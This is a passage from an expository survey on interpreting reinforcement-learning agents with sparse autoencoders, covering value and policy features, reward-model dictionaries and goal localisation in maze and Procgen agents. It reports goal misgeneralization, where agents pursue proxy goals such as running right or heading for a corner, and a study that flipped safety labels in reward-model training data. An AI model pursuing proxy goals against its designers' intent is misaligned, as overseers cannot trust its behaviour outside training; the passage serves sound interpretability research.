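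DuPlessie (2025) followed this up with 24 models in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*. The best players consistently had 400 to 550 live features, and beyond a certain point, models with fewer dead features played worse. The relationship explained only 33% of the variation. DuPlessie suggests that 400 to 550 may be the right number of features for this game and network size, but also considers that the network may avoid superposition or that the SAEs may generalise badly. Changing the dictionary's width and sparsity and trying to revive dead features would help to distinguish these explanations. If the number of live features changed with the settings, it would reflect the SAE more than the agent.

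### Adding the action scores to the loss

A researcher can also push a dictionary towards one output by changing its loss. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a transformer trained by an actor-critic method. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), the agent places each object in one of four buckets, and one of two hidden rules determines which bucket is correct for each shape. The agent has to infer the current rule from which moves the game accepts.

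The SAE takes as input the activations from which the agent chooses an object's coordinates and a bucket. With $h$ for such an activation, $z$ for its sparse code, $\ell$ for the agent's action scores and $G$ for a linear layer that predicts them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{h} - h\|^2 + \beta\|z\|_1 + \alpha\|G(z) - \ell\|^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The last term favours features that help predict actions. Suppose a shape feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.05 and leave the action error unchanged, while a bucket feature would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.03 but the action error by 0.5. The bucket feature would lower the total loss by $0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.08$, compared with 0.05 for the shape feature, so the SAE would learn the bucket feature even though it reconstructs the activation less well.

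The results do favour buckets. For each shape and bucket, the study selects the features that are precise enough, meaning that a given share of the decisions on which they are active involve that shape or bucket. Recall is the share of the relevant decisions on which at least one selected feature is active:

| Concept | Average recall, required precision 30–98% | Recall, required precision 80% | Precision of the group at 80% |
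|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| Chosen shape | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |

Recall for buckets is perfect, but when any feature in a bucket's group is active, the agent chooses that bucket only 51% of the time. A group's precision can be low even if each of its features is precise. For example, suppose two features are active on the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active on 20 wrong ones where the other is inactive. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but together they have a precision of only $80/120 = 67\%$.

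The extra loss term may not be the only reason for the difference. The bucket is part of the action, whereas the agent selects a shape only through an object's coordinates. Repeating the analysis with $\alpha = 0$ would show how much the term contributes.

Some features represent more than an action. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2 and the move succeeds. Uncertain and safe moves should differ in expected reward, so such features could be useful to the critic. The study doesn't examine the critic's output, however.

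### Reward models as an analogue of the value head

The closest tested analogue of a value-head dictionary comes from reward models, which are language models with a head that outputs a single number, as a critic does. The number rates how good a finished response is instead of estimating future reward, and no policy head shares the model's layers. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other.

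*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fitted an SAE to the residual stream of trained reward models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, three quarters of the way through the network. The SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. Several nonlinear layers follow this site, so a feature's effect on the score isn't constant.

They ranked features by how differently they respond to the two responses in a pair. With $h_i^+$ for the total activation of feature $i$ on preferred responses, $h_i^-$ for the total on rejected ones and $C$ for the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, the ranking uses the absolute value of

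$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. The top feature, number 1472, scored 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as active on harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. A positive score means the feature is more active on preferred responses, which is odd for a feature that responds to harmful content. Either 0.59 is the absolute value, or the description misses something, such as refusals that mention the harmful request.

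Shi and colleagues used 32 safety-related features to choose which training pairs to alter. Swapping the labels of the pairs with the strongest safety signal made newly trained reward models much worse on safety and hardly affected their chat scores. Removing the pairs with the weakest signal improved safety. The features are therefore useful for finding important training data, but these experiments don't measure their value effect. Measuring it would require removing a feature inside the reward model and recording the change in the score.

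In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the effect of each feature is known because the SAE is part of the model. They fitted an SAE halfway through a language model, removed all later layers and trained a linear head on the sparse features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The score $r$ is exactly a weighted sum of feature activations. A feature for ethical considerations has a weight of $+0.000706$, and one for harmful advice has $-0.000877$. If both had an activation of 10, the first would add 0.0071 to the score and the second would subtract 0.0088.

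Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the scores on a safety dataset and barely changed those on an unrelated dataset. The small change on the unrelated dataset follows from the formula if the feature is rarely active there. A reward model is mainly used to compare responses to the same prompt, and its preference doesn't change if the scores of a safe and an unsafe response rise equally. The change in the difference between those two scores would therefore be a better measure than the rise in scores on the safety dataset.

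The sparse features didn't reduce the model's accuracy. A version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while a conventional model with 7.5 billion scored 71.8. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4. A model can therefore score fairly well without the trained encoder, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

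Zhang and colleagues also compared SAE positions in a language model with 28 layers:

| SAE after layer | Parameters kept, excluding the SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 billion | 36.2 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 53.6 |
| 14 | 1.5 billion | 62.5 |
| 21 | 2.25 billion | 64.2 |
| 28 | 3 billion | 62.9 |

The score rises steeply up to the middle layers and then changes little. Changing the total number of features or the number of active features had much less effect, with all scores between 62 and 64. However, the comparison of layers doesn't isolate the effect of the attachment site, because placing the SAE later also leaves a larger model to train. Training also changes the layers below the SAE while its encoder stays fixed, so the features may no longer mean what they did when the SAE was fitted.

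Applying this design to a trained agent would replace its critic with a new one. To study the existing critic, a researcher can leave the network unchanged and fit a linear function from a torso dictionary's features to the value output. If a few features predict the value accurately in new episodes, the torso dictionary gives a compact description of the critic's estimates. The researcher can then remove those features to test whether the critic uses them. If the prediction is poor, a dictionary inside the value head is worth the extra work, because the later layers may combine torso features in ways that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

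## Testing whether value features and action features separate

In a torso dictionary, some features could mainly affect the value and others the policy, or most features could affect both. The claim that value and policy features separate is easy to confuse with two others. One is that the two heads use different directions of the torso's output, and the other is that an actor and a critic without shared layers learn different information.

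None of these claims implies the others. If the value head and policy head use directions at right angles to each other, a feature whose direction lies halfway between them still affects both outputs. Two decoupled networks can retain the same information but arrange it in different features.

### Comparing the heads' directions

If the policy and value heads are linear, a researcher can compare the directions they depend on using only the weights. For a torso vector of 256 numbers and 15 actions, the policy depends on at most 14 directions and the value on one, $u$. The researcher projects $u$ onto the space spanned by the policy's directions and calculates what share of $u$'s squared length lies in that space.

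On average, a random direction has 1/256 of its squared length in each dimension, so the chance level is $14/256$, or about 5.5%. About nine in ten random directions would fall between 3% and 9%. A measured share of 40% would mean that the heads use much of the same content, while a share very close to zero would suggest that training had separated them. A share of 5% isn't evidence of separation, because unrelated directions would give about the same result. For a maze agent with five actions, the chance level is $4/256$, or about 1.6%.

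This comparison ignores how the activations vary. In the four-number corridor example, the policy depends on $h_1$ and the value is $0.5h_1 + h_3$, so only 20% of the value direction's squared length lies along $h_1$. But if $h_1$ and $h_3$ were perfectly correlated, the value would also be perfectly correlated with the difference between the action scores. The researcher should therefore also measure the correlation between the outputs on recorded states.

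### Scoring each feature

For a single feature with decoder direction $d_i$, the value head's weights give the change in value per unit of activation, $u \cdot d_i$. For the policy, the researcher first subtracts the average of all actions' weight vectors from each one, because a change shared by all logits has no effect. With $\bar{w}_j$ for the centred weights of action $j$, the two scores are

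$$\text{value effect} = \frac{m_i\,|u \cdot d_i|}{\sigma_V}, \qquad \text{policy effect} = \frac{m_i \sqrt{\sum_j (\bar{w}_j \cdot d_i)^2}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's average activation on the states where it is active. $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the value over all states, and $\sigma_\ell$ is the corresponding spread of the centred logits. Without these two divisors, multiplying all rewards by 10 could make every feature look like a value feature.

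The following invented features belong to the four-number example, with $\sigma_V = 0.6$ and $\sigma_\ell = 2$:

| Feature | Direction | Average activation | Value effect | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path to the right | $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Gem one step away | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dark background | $(0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The gem feature changes the value by 1 per unit of activation, and the path feature changes it by 0.5. But the gem feature is usually only weakly active, so its typical effect on the value is half the path feature's. The background feature has the highest activation but affects neither output.

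One way to test for separation across a whole dictionary is to count the features that have large effects on both outputs. Suppose 200 of 4,096 features have a large value effect and 300 have a large policy effect. If these effects were independent, about 15 features ($200 \times 300 / 4096$) would have both. An overlap of 2 would suggest that the features separate, while an overlap of 120 would suggest that they don't. Strongly active features tend to have larger effects on both outputs, which inflates the overlap, so the comparison should use features with similar activation.

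In board games, the average subtracted from the weights should cover only the legal moves, as in Xiao and Wilson's method. The policy's directions then change from position to position, and a position with one legal move has no policy effect to measure.

If the heads have hidden layers, the researcher has to remove the feature by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activation and running the rest of the network. One pass gives the effects on both the policy and the value for that state. For small changes in the logits, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so taking its square root makes it more comparable to the change in value. The effects can also vary between states, so the researcher should look at their distribution as well as the average. On average, a feature that matters for the policy in one state in ten and for the value in the other nine would look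 like a feature that always affects both.

### Splitting the effect on Q-values

As in the Ms. Pac-Man example, a feature's effect on a Q-network splits into its average change $\bar{q}$, which resembles a value effect, and the differences from that average, which determine the favoured actions. If the feature changes the estimates for $n$ actions by $q_1, \dots, q_n$, then

$$\sum_a q_a^2 = n\bar{q}^2 + \sum_a (q_a - \bar{q})^2$$

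For the Ms. Pac-Man network with nine joystick positions, a random change would have on average 1/9 (11%) of its squared length in the first part. If the shares for a dictionary's features were far above or below 11%, that would be evidence of separation.

The average change can mislead, because a greedy agent's expected return depends on the action it will take. Suppose a feature lowers the estimates for two poor actions by 3 and leaves the best action's estimate unchanged. The average change is $-2$, which accounts for 12 of the total squared change of 18. Yet the agent would choose the same action and expect the same return. The change in the best action's estimate is therefore worth recording alongside the average.

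Bista's textbook describes dueling networks, whose architecture has a similar split, with one branch for state value and another for action advantage. A dictionary can be attached to each branch separately.

Action values and policies are closely related, but a network may still need different representations for them. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in 9×9 Go. A network whose policy and action values shared one output representation learned much less effectively than one with separate heads. The experiment measured only playing strength, so it doesn't show which features the two outputs needed.

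### Why one feature can appear to serve both outputs

A researcher who looks only at when features are active could mistake a value feature for a move feature, or the reverse, because winning positions often have distinctive best moves. In chess, for example, a forced mate often begins with a check, so a feature for "mate is available" would be active both when the value is high and when the network's top move is a check. The same mistake is possible with the value and move features in Leela's layer 14.

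Comparing states that share an action or a value helps to tell value features from action features. In the corridor game, squares 2 and 3 call for the same action but have different values, so a difference in a feature's activation between them can't be due to the action. Swapping the coin and gem produces mirrored states that have the same value but call for opposite actions. A value feature should activate differently on squares 2 and 3 but not on the mirrored states, while an action feature should do the opposite.

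The SAE can also create mixed features. Suppose the torso represents "high value" as $(1, 0)$ and "go right" as $(0, 1)$, and adds them to get $(1, 1)$ when both hold. Separate features for the two have a total activation of 2 in that state, while a single feature with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ has an activation of 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty by 29%. In a top-k SAE, the single feature also takes up one of the k active features instead of two. An SAE with room for an extra feature would therefore tend to learn "high value and go right", which affects both outputs even though the network represents the two facts separately.

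The more often a particular value and direction occur together in the training data, the more the SAE gains from combining them into one feature. To test whether a mixed feature comes from the agent or the SAE, researchers can balance the data and train dictionaries of several widths. If narrower dictionaries have separate features for value and direction, and wider ones add a feature for the combination, the mixed feature probably comes from the SAE's sparsity penalty.

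### What a separate actor and critic learn

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of actors and critics in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They estimated how much information the vectors $Z$ before the heads contain about different quantities, and didn't use dictionaries.

They first explain why the actor's and critic's representations might differ, using an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part, earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and has to stop if it accepts a defective part. A level specifies the types, number and order of the parts. They define the best representation as the one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct states. The actor needs only two states, accept and reject, while the critic needs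 one for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, half of the parts are defective, and three parts are left. A perfect inspector earns 3. An inspector that knows only how many parts are left does best by rejecting them all, which earns 1.5 on average, compared with 0.875 for accepting them all. The critic's ideal representation therefore doesn't help distinguish good parts from defective ones.

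To see whether trained networks differ in this way, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. They used PPO and two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG, in versions with and without a shared torso. In the PPO results below, each percentage is the change from the shared network:

| Measure | What a high value means | Decoupled actor | Decoupled critic |
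|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z; L)$ | The vector reveals which training level the agent is in | $-20\%$ | $+35\%$ |
| $I(Z; V)$ | The vector predicts the return | $+37\%$ | $+41\%$ |
| $I((Z, Z'); A)$ | Two consecutive vectors reveal the action taken between them | $+23\%$ | $-48\%$ |
| $I(Z; Z')$ | Pairs of consecutive vectors are easy to tell from other pairs | $-96\%$ | $+324\%$ |

The actor and critic differ greatly on three of the four measures but hardly at all on value. Garcin and colleagues found broadly the same specialisation with PPG and DCPG.

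The action measure tests whether the agent's action can be inferred from two consecutive vectors, not which action the policy prefers. If one vector encodes the agent's position as square 2 and the next encodes it as square 3, we can infer that the agent moved right, even if neither vector would help to choose a move. A dictionary could therefore score highly because it has features for the agent's position, and those features might have little effect on the policy.

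Level identity matters because an actor that recognises training levels can memorise what to do in each. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the agent's expected return can be on new levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

$Z_A$ is the actor's vector, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is at least twice the largest possible return. A 20% reduction in level information lowers this limit by about 11%. The limit may be far above the actual gap, so the 11% drop doesn't predict how much better the agent will do.

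### Why the actor has more value information

Surprisingly, the value information in the actor rises by 37% when the value loss no longer trains any of its layers. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data the agent collects. The critic's estimates determine the advantages, which change the policy and therefore the states the agent visits. They found that observations collected by decoupled PPO agents contained more information about the return than those collected by agents whose actor and critic share layers.

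To separate the data from the network, they divided the information in $Z$ by the information in the observations. These are the shares for PPO:

| Information about | Shared torso | Decoupled actor | Decoupled critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 89.3% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Level identity | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |

The shared torso and the decoupled actor retain nearly the same share of the value information in their observations. For illustration, suppose the observations contain 1 bit about the return for the shared agent and 1.36 bits for the decoupled one. The shared torso would then retain 0.89 bits (89%) and the actor 1.23 bits (90%). The actor would retain more bits only because its observations contain more.

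The other possible explanation is that the advantages also teach the actor to extract what the critic extracts. Garcin and colleagues say the nearly constant share appears to disprove this for PPO. The test isn't very sensitive, because the two shares have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, and their results for level identity favor the explanation. When they trained the critic with an extra objective that arranges its vectors by differences in value, the decoupled actor's share of level information rose from 52% to 60%, with standard errors of 3 points. The policy can't choose which level it plays, so a change in the available level information can't easily explain the rise.

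Some of the differences could also come from the amount of training rather than decoupling itself. In Procgen, the shared PPO network was trained for three passes over each batch of data on both objectives, whereas the decoupled actor was trained for one pass and the decoupled critic for nine. Network size is a less likely explanation for the better performance of decoupled agents, since they also outperformed shared networks with four times as many parameters.

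The shares also depend on the algorithm. Decoupling raised the actor's share of level information from 70.0% to 75.5% with PPG but lowered it with PPO. A dictionary trained on one algorithm's actor is therefore a poor guide to what another algorithm's actor contains.

### Should the actor learn to predict value?

PPG trains the actor to predict value on purpose. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, introduced the algorithm to retain the benefits of a shared torso without its conflicts between objectives. The policy and value have separate networks, but the policy network has an additional value head. After every 32 rounds of ordinary PPO training, the algorithm trains the policy network on

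$$L^{joint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_{aux}(s) - V^{targ}\big)^2 + \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_{old} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $V_{aux}$ is the output of the additional head. The first term makes the actor's layers more useful for predicting value, a step known as distillation. The second penalises changes to the policy while this happens. PPG learned from less experience than PPO in nearly every Procgen game.

Cobbe and colleagues also report that sharing features between policy and value is critical in Procgen, because PPO with fully separate networks did much worse. But Garcin and colleagues found that decoupled PPO did better on both training and new levels. The number of passes may explain part of the conflict. Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass is nearly always enough for the policy, while the value benefits from more, and Garcin and colleagues chose settings that follow this pattern.

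Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue against training the actor on value. Their example is two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose opening views are equivalent except for their colours. The best action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the starting values are 9.76 and 9.51. The opening view doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can predict the difference only by memorising which background belongs to which level. If the actor and critic share a torso, the policy might then come to depend on the background too.

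These two views are a natural matched pair for a dictionary study. A background feature that distinguishes them should affect the value estimate, and any effect on the policy would be a sign of the overfitting that Raileanu and Fergus describe.

Their alternative, DAAC, trains the actor to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value. The advantage of moving right should be similar in both levels, because it compares actions within the same state. These are the average scores over all Procgen games, scaled so that PPO scores 100:

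| Algorithm | What the actor also predicts | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | Value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |

PPG did better on training levels and DAAC did better on new ones, which fits the argument about memorisation, but the algorithms also differ in other ways. A more direct test on four games changed only DAAC's prediction target, from advantage to value, and this lowered its scores on new levels.

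Raileanu and Fergus also observed that PPO agents trained on more levels had higher value errors and better scores on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because more levels are harder to memorise, which would raise both the errors and the scores even if sharing a torso did no harm.

Garcin and colleagues suggest that both sides could be partly right. Some value information holds in any level, such as the goal being close, while some applies only to a memorised level, such as its background colour. The total splits accordingly:

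$$I(Z; V) = I(Z; V \mid L) + \big[I(Z; L) - I(Z; L \mid V)\big]$$

The first term is the value information that remains useful within a known level, and the bracketed term is the part tied to the level's identity. PPG distils value from a batch 32 times as large as PPO's, so it should favour the first kind. In their experiments, the actor's value information and performance both increased only when distillation used large, varied batches. They found no noticeable benefit from predicting advantages, which conflicts with Raileanu and Fergus's results.

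*DNA* (2022) describes an algorithm that also distils value into a separate policy network, but with only the current batch instead of a large one. It uses a separate, constrained training phase to limit the conflict between the two objectives.

Distillation may put value features in an actor whether or not the policy uses them. PPG makes this easy to test because its policy and additional value head share every layer except their final linear ones. A researcher can fit a dictionary to the last shared layer and calculate both effect scores for each feature. If many features had a large value effect and almost no policy effect, the actor would contain value information that its final policy layer doesn't use.

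### Looking for value estimates inside a policy

A researcher may also want to find an actor's value estimate without knowing the correct values. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, tried this with PPO agents that play Pong against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate networks for policy and value. Pong is a zero-sum game, so if a state is worth 0.8 to one player, it should be worth $-0.8$ to the other. With $s$ and $s'$ for the two players' views of the same moment, they trained a probe $f$ to minimise

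$$\big(f(s) + f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1-|f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1-|f(s')|\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term makes the two values opposite, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0 everywhere.

The probe found something like a value in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. A probe can get as low a loss from these facts as from a value estimate. For example, a probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and $-1$ when it is on the other side gives opposite outputs for the two players, so its loss is zero. The probe's failure to find a value estimate in the policy network therefore doesn't show that the network lacks one.

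Probes trained on the critic's outputs found value information in the policy network. But such a probe could combine the ball's position and direction into an estimate that the policy never computes. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration. They didn't measure the probes' accuracy, and their critic predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed the player, which left little variation in value to detect. They also trained agents with a shared torso but didn't examine them.

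Researchers could use an SAE to look for such information without assuming a zero-sum game. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) fits a top-k SAE with 2,048 features to a robot policy's activations over 500 task attempts, to look for features associated with success and failure. A feature that predicts failure could represent an estimate of the outcome or a movement the robot makes after dropping an object. Comparing moments with the same movement but different outcomes would help separate these explanations.

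### Why the question remains open for a shared torso

The results from decoupled networks show what an actor or critic retains when it doesn't have to serve the other. A shared torso has to serve both, and the total amount of information in it doesn't show how that information is arranged. Suppose a torso has to represent whether the value is high or low and whether to go left or right, and the four combinations are equally likely. The mutual information is 2 bits whether the torso uses separate directions for value and action or a different direction for each combination, but only separate directions give features that affect one output and not the other.

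The behavioural results also don't show whether value features and action features separate. Sharing a torso can harm generalisation if one background feature affects both heads, but also if the value loss uses up capacity that the policy needs, which doesn't require any feature to affect both heads.

No known study has fitted dictionaries to both an actor and a critic, or to the torso and heads of one agent. Xiao and Wilson come closest by comparing dictionaries for a policy's hidden activations and for its action scores, but both sites are on the policy side.

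Xiao and Wilson's language-model results show how the choice of training target could make value features and action features look separate when they are not. In all 18 comparisons, SAEs trained without the output layer's amplification were better at reconstructing the activations before that amplification, while SAEs trained on the output scores were better at reconstructing those scores in 17 of the 18. A dictionary trained on an agent's action scores and another trained on its value would probably differ for the same reason, even if the torso used one set of features for both. The test therefore needs a single dictionary trained on the torso's activations, with each feature's effect measured on both the action scores and the value.

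Such a test could also show whether separation depends on training. A researcher could train several PPO agents that differ only in the weight of the value loss, $c_1$, and count the features in each that affect both value and action. The researcher could also test PPG's single-network version, which lets the value loss change the shared layers only in the distillation phase, yet performed almost as well as the two-network version. If its shared layers had fewer mixed features than PPO's at a similar level of play, the timing of the value updates would be a likely cause.

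## Choosing a site to find goals

A goal representation has to track what the agent pursues, and changing it has to redirect the agent's behaviour. In the corridor game with swapped items, a feature for the gem's position should switch sides whenever the gem does. If a researcher copied the feature's activation from the mirrored level, the agent should walk away from the real gem.

A feature that tracks the gem's position but has no effect on behaviour may only represent that position. An action feature such as "go left" can also turn the agent round, but it sends the agent left wherever the gem is.

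### Why the value head looks like the right place

The critic estimates future reward, so the states it rates highly should reveal the agent's goals. *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that a critic head may be a much simpler interface for interpreting and directly editing a system's values. This head also has only one output, so each feature's effect on it is easy to measure.

However, a PPO agent doesn't use its value head when it plays, so editing a feature there can't change its actions, and no feature there can meet the second condition. In an AlphaZero-style program, the same edit would change the search and could change the move.

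A value estimate is also a forecast, so it rises in any state that usually comes before a reward. In one game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An accurate critic should rate a state higher if the agent holds a key it can still use. A value feature for keys would therefore fit either an agent that wants keys or one that collects them only to open chests. Behaviour in new levels is better evidence of which the agent is doing. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, the agent played levels with twice as many keys as chests and went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

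### The actor and critic in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues also found that an actor and critic can learn different proxy goals. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In test levels where the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

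Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by recording its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though these maps alone couldn't rule out some influence from the coin.

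Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, the agent should have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Instead, it walked through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower on the other side. They conclude that the actor's proxy goal is to move right, while the critic's is to reach the wall.

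"Goal" is a loose word for what the critic values, since a PPO critic doesn't act. The agent had never been beyond an end wall in training, so the actor's and the critic's outputs there are both extrapolations. Moving right and valuing the wall fit the training levels equally well, and nothing in training required the actor and critic to match elsewhere. The experiment still shows that a researcher who knew only the critic's preferences would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

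Because this agent has a shared torso, the actor and critic received the same activations, so their disagreement arose in the layers after the split. The torso must distinguish the two sides of the wall, because the value differs between them. A dictionary fitted to the torso might contain a wall feature that has a large effect on the value and a small effect on the policy. Ranking features only by their effect on the value could put this feature first and wrongly suggest that the agent would stop at the wall. No known study has fitted a dictionary to this agent.

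### A preference without a feature

The actor's proxy goal might not appear in a dictionary. Suppose the policy head is linear, and let $w$ be the difference between its weights for right and left, and $b$ the difference between its biases. The difference between the two logits then decomposes like the output of a linear value layer, with a constant term of $w \cdot b_{dec} + b$. If this term equals 3, the agent's probability of choosing right rather than left is 0.95 even when no feature is active and the reconstruction error is zero. The features may then explain only when the agent jumps or stops, while its preference for moving right comes from the constant term.

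A researcher can replace the activation with $b_{dec}$ and check which action the policy prefers. If the policy still favours right, there may be no feature that represents "right".

### Cheese channels in the maze agent

The maze agent offers better evidence of a location that guides behaviour. In its training levels, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

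They then looked for channels that represent the cheese about halfway through the torso, after the first residual block of the second of three convolutional stages. By visual inspection, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose positive activations moved with the cheese. To test whether these channels carried mainly the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

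An earlier account of the work by Mini and colleagues includes a control with 11 other channels. These are the average changes in action probabilities over 30 mazes:

| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But their effect was also fairly large when the location was the same, so they probably carry other information too. The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the mouse has no real choice.

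Setting a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a target. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give $(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3)^{1/3} = 0.6$. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

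Even with a probability of 0.695 at each step, the mouse would follow a direct 20-step path less than once in 1,000 attempts, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

In another test, they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting it throughout the maze made moves towards the cheese much less probable, but adding it had no effect. Mini and colleagues report that the vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese was in the same place, whereas random changes of similar size made the policy partly incoherent. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to hide the cheese at one location rather than reduce a general desire for cheese.

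A reader of that account objected that channel 55 might encode only the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that the motivation is the whole computation that draws the mouse to a place, including the channel that marks the place. Another was that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under different conditions.

The mouse sometimes ignores the cheese, and it also sometimes ignores a location marked by an edit to channel 55. The channel therefore tracks a possible target even when the mouse is pursuing something else. A dictionary trained at this site could contain features for the locations of both targets but have no feature for which one the mouse will choose.

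### Action channels near the end of the torso

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, where the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was among the channels that changed most between the two mazes. Its total activation is high when the mouse should go up, and channel 73's is high when the mouse should go right.

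When the cheese was in the top-right region and channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was strongly active, the mouse still went right in 98% of mazes, but towards the cheese in only 33% and towards the corner in 65%. The channel therefore still predicted the mouse's action but no longer reliably predicted the path to the cheese.

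Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. In all 1,000 mazes, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese was in the bottom-right corner. The mouse rarely needed to go up, so weakening any tendency to go up should help. The result is good evidence that the channel affects the action, but not that it represents the corner as a goal.

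An SAE this late in the torso may therefore show what the agent is about to do, while the reason is represented in earlier layers. It could learn a feature for "go up" without distinguishing going up to reach the cheese from going up to reach the corner.

### Several targets in Heist

Heist, another Procgen game, requires the agent to choose between several visible targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. For this game, researchers analysed a PPO agent with only five convolutional layers.

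They first placed one item at a time at the end of the same path. They found channels that were active for all four items at different strengths, rather than separate channels for each item. In conv4a, a late convolutional layer, the average activations over time for different items had a correlation of 0.93.

In a maze with four arms and no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but in only 52% of trials.

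The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects items, activations there rise towards zero, so adding a constant imitates a later stage of the game. This explains why the agent switches to the green key, but not why subtracting a constant sends it to the red one. Setting the activations in three arms to zero always sent the agent to the fourth, which is more direct evidence. When the researchers shuffled the items, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, so the activations mark places rather than particular items.

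The same researchers trained SAEs on conv3a and conv4a with four times as many features as channels, and repeated each fit five times. When SAE reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent retained 102% of its performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. The SAEs did not separate the items, and a single feature could steer the agent towards different items depending on how strongly it was activated. However, most successful edits needed activations above the 99.9th percentile of normal play, so they may not show how the agent ordinarily chooses between items.

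The researchers took the SAE result as evidence that the network shares channels between items, but the result may also reflect the SAEs' settings. A dictionary with four times as many features as channels has more than enough features to copy every channel in both directions, so an SAE with a weak sparsity penalty could explain nearly all the variance without finding any new structure. Fitting dictionaries with fewer active features would test this explanation.

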